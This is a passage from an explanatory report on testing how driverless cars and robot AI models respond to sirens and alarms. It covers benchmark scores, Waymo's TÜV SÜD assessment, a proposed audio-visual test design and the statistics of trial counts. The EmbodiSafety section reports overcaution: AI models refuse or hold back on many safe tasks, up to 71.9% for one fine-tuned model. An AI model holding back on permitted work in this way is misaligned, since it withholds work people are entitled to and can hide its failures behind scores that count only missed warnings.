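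| Gemma 3 12B | 26.7% | 21.4% | 36.2% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | 22.9% | 0% | 37.2% | 0% |

The published scores imply that 74 videos were normal, 25 were near misses and 6 were collisions. Qwen scored highest by calling every video normal. MiniCPM was the only model to identify any collisions. It found three of the six, but it reported 48 collisions in total.

SIREN-Bench could become a test of how cars respond to sirens. Testers would need to put the sensors on a vehicle that has to give way, let that vehicle's software drive, and generate the siren's sound from the positions that the simulator already records. The researchers would also need to run each situation at several levels of the siren setting, which they plan to do, because each situation now has only one level and nobody can separate the effect of the setting from that of the road.

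### A robot safety test without alarms

Tests of robot safety can also leave out sound. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,632 test samples based on 844 visual scenarios in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. Each sample gives the AI model a goal, sometimes a little written context, and either a single image (1,092 samples) or a sequence of two to eight images (540 samples). An alarm could therefore appear only in words or as something visible, such as a red light.

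The model can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. In the image sequences, it can also recover from a failure or call a person. It has to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Its answer counts only if it passes every check that applies. Most of these responses would suit alarms too. For example, a robot might take precautions around a jackhammer but call a person about a carbon monoxide alarm.

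Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the existing models, with 56.1% of its answers fully correct on single images and 61.5% on sequences. But it held back unnecessarily on 49.2% of the safe tasks with single images and 42.1% of those with sequences. GPT-6 Astra was close behind, with 55.8% and 57.2% of its answers fully correct, and it held back unnecessarily less often, on 41.7% and 26.3% of the safe tasks. The sequences include only 57 safe tasks, so Claude's true rate of overcaution on them could plausibly be from 30% to 55%.

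Cui and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on about 40,000 examples. On the sequences, its share of fully correct answers rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it no longer went ahead in cases that called for refusal, precautions, a question or human help. However, it held back on 71.9% of safe tasks, up from 47.4%. A machine that was overcautious in this way could still score well on a siren test that counted only missed warnings.

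The researchers also removed one input at a time. With single images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% when given every input, 32.3% without the image and 13.2% without the written task. Removing the sound from a driving or robot test would likewise show how much a system relies on its microphones.

### Closed courses and the assessment of Waymo

Tests on a closed course can check a car's whole response to a real siren, from detecting the sound to changing how it drives. In December 2024, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had independently assessed its first-responder programme. TÜV SÜD found that the programme met the industry's guidelines and used closed-course tests to confirm abilities that Waymo had developed with first responders, including recognising officers' instructions and handling active accident scenes.

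Whether TÜV SÜD confirmed siren detection is less clear. Waymo listed it among the features it had refined with first responders' help, but not among the abilities TÜV SÜD confirmed. Waymo gave only examples of those abilities, so siren detection may have been one of them. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Officially Certified Against Crashing Into Emergency Vehicles* went further and reported that the cars had been certified for advanced detection of sirens.

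Waymo's announcement gives no number of trials, pass rate, siren distances or background noise levels. It also doesn't mention hidden ambulances or false sirens. It is therefore evidence that the cars could do certain things on a test course, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would fail in traffic.

TÜV SÜD used guidelines from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to the engineering body SAE. *Best Practice for First Responder Interactions with Fleet-Managed Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2024) describes how emergency crews may encounter a driverless vehicle and sets out what a company's interaction plan should contain, with a checklist. AVSC recommends that developers write such a plan, publish it, keep it up to date and make training available, but doing all of this doesn't ensure that a car will detect sirens.

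Other guidance also focuses on preparing people for the vehicles. *Law Enforcement, First Responder and Crash Investigation Preparation for Automated Vehicle Technology* (2024), from GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, looks for ways to introduce the vehicles without significantly disrupting crews' work. GHSA has also developed an online course with Waymo for police, firefighters, ambulance staff and tow-truck operators. AVSC's *Best Practice for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle Immediate Post-Crash Behaviors and Interactions* (2025) includes recommendations for evaluating the vehicle's own behavior, but only immediately after a crash.

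TÜV SÜD later audited how Waymo manages its safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff, and found that the process met an AVSC guideline and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit examined how Waymo assembles evidence of safety and did not include a new driving test.

The failures of 2026 involved some of the abilities that TÜV SÜD had confirmed. In Austin, several Waymos stayed still while firefighters and police signalled them to move. In November, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could stop obeying a person directing traffic. In its July letter, NHTSA also complained of automated vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, but it named no company. Sound is not known to have been a factor in either Waymo case.

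These failures don't prove that the assessment was wrong. A car that fails to follow hand signals 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row. The software also changed after the assessment. The release that caused the school-bus fault, for example, came eight months later.

### Encounters on the road

Ordinary traffic provides more encounters with emergency vehicles than any test course can. Waymo's vehicles encounter an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. At that rate, a million miles of driving includes about 10,000 encounters, with real echoes, weather and drivers.

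Failures are hard to find because a car that never detects an ambulance may log no encounter to review. A failure rate based only on the car's log would therefore be too low. Companies could find missed encounters by comparing their logs with ambulance services' records of vehicle positions and siren use, where these exist. They would also need to keep recordings of the sound outside the car to tell a missed siren from one that was inaudible there.

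Road logs also can't show what the car would have done if the siren had been silent or the building hadn't been there, so finding out requires a controlled test.

### A test for audio-visual conflict

Swapped-soundtrack tests make a video's sound conflict with its picture, but the model usually only has to describe the video or answer questions about it. A driving test could instead independently vary whether a siren is audible, whether the car has a clear view in the siren's direction, and whether an emergency vehicle is really coming.

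*LANTERN* (2026), a set of driving tests in CARLA, offers a precedent for changing whether a hazard is present while keeping the setting the same. In the control version of one scenario, the pedestrian is removed but the object that hid them remains. A car that brakes in both versions is reacting to the setting rather than the pedestrian. In some scenarios, *LANTERN* also keeps unrelated vehicles out of the way so that they can't make the car stop before the hazard appears.

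For sirens, the three variables produce eight cases:

| Siren audible | View | Emergency vehicle coming | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clear | Yes | Give way |
| Yes | Blocked | Yes | Slow early, then give way |
| Yes | Clear | No | Continue, perhaps after slowing briefly |
| Yes | Blocked | No | Slow, then continue once the way is clear |
| No | Clear | Yes | Give way to the flashing lights |
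| No | Blocked | Yes | Approach the corner carefully and give way when the vehicle appears |
| No | Clear | No | Continue |
| No | Blocked | No | Continue with normal care |

On a closed course, testers could block the car's view with a row of lorries and play the false siren through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker would need to match the real siren's loudness and pattern, and move in some trials, or the car might pass the test by recognising the loudspeaker. Testers should also run the cases in random order and vary the timing so that developers can't tune the software to a fixed sequence.

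The most informative test compares how the car responds to a hidden ambulance with its siren on and with its siren off. If the car does better with the siren on, the difference measures the benefit of hearing it. If the car does equally well in both cases, it is either not using the sound or already driving slowly enough to cope without it.

Four scores would cover the main ways to fail:

- **Misses:** the car enters the emergency vehicle's path, or forces it to brake or steer around the car.
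- **Needless stops:** the car stops when no emergency vehicle is coming. Testers would count brief slowing separately because it costs much less.
- **Time to clear the path:** the time from the siren reaching a set loudness at the car until the emergency vehicle has a free route. A separate microphone should start the clock, because the car's own detector may respond late.
- **Recovery:** the time from the end of the warning until the car drives normally again, and whether it needs remote assistance to do so.

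Testers should also save the siren detector's output, the estimated direction and the planned manoeuvre. Without these records, it would be unclear which step failed in a trial, as it is for most of the incidents in Austin and San Francisco. Any overall failure rate should weight each case by how often it occurs on the road, because false sirens may be much more or less common in traffic than in the test.

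### How many trials are enough?

If a car fails in a fraction p of encounters, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean encounters, a tester can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A car that fails once in 200 encounters on average would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters. If the car fails once in 300 encounters, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

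Running each of the eight cases 300 times would take 2,400 trials, or 50 eight-hour days at ten minutes per trial. Adding four siren directions and three car speeds would multiply that by 12, to 600 days. A sensible plan would be to run most combinations in simulation and repeat a few on a closed course to check that the results are similar. For sirens, this requires a simulator with realistic sound.

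The trials also have to be independent. SIREN-Bench has 7,062 prediction samples, but they come from only seven episodes and overlap heavily, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If a system made no errors in those samples, the 3/n rule would wrongly put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.04%. If each episode counts as one trial, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 35%.

Road logs can supply 30,000 encounters in about three million miles. But if only 1% of them involved an ambulance hidden until the last moment, the logs would contain 300 of the cases where hearing matters most. The limit also applies only to the software that was driving at the time. After a major update, a company can rerun its simulations quickly, but it would have to repeat enough track tests to show that the earlier results still hold.
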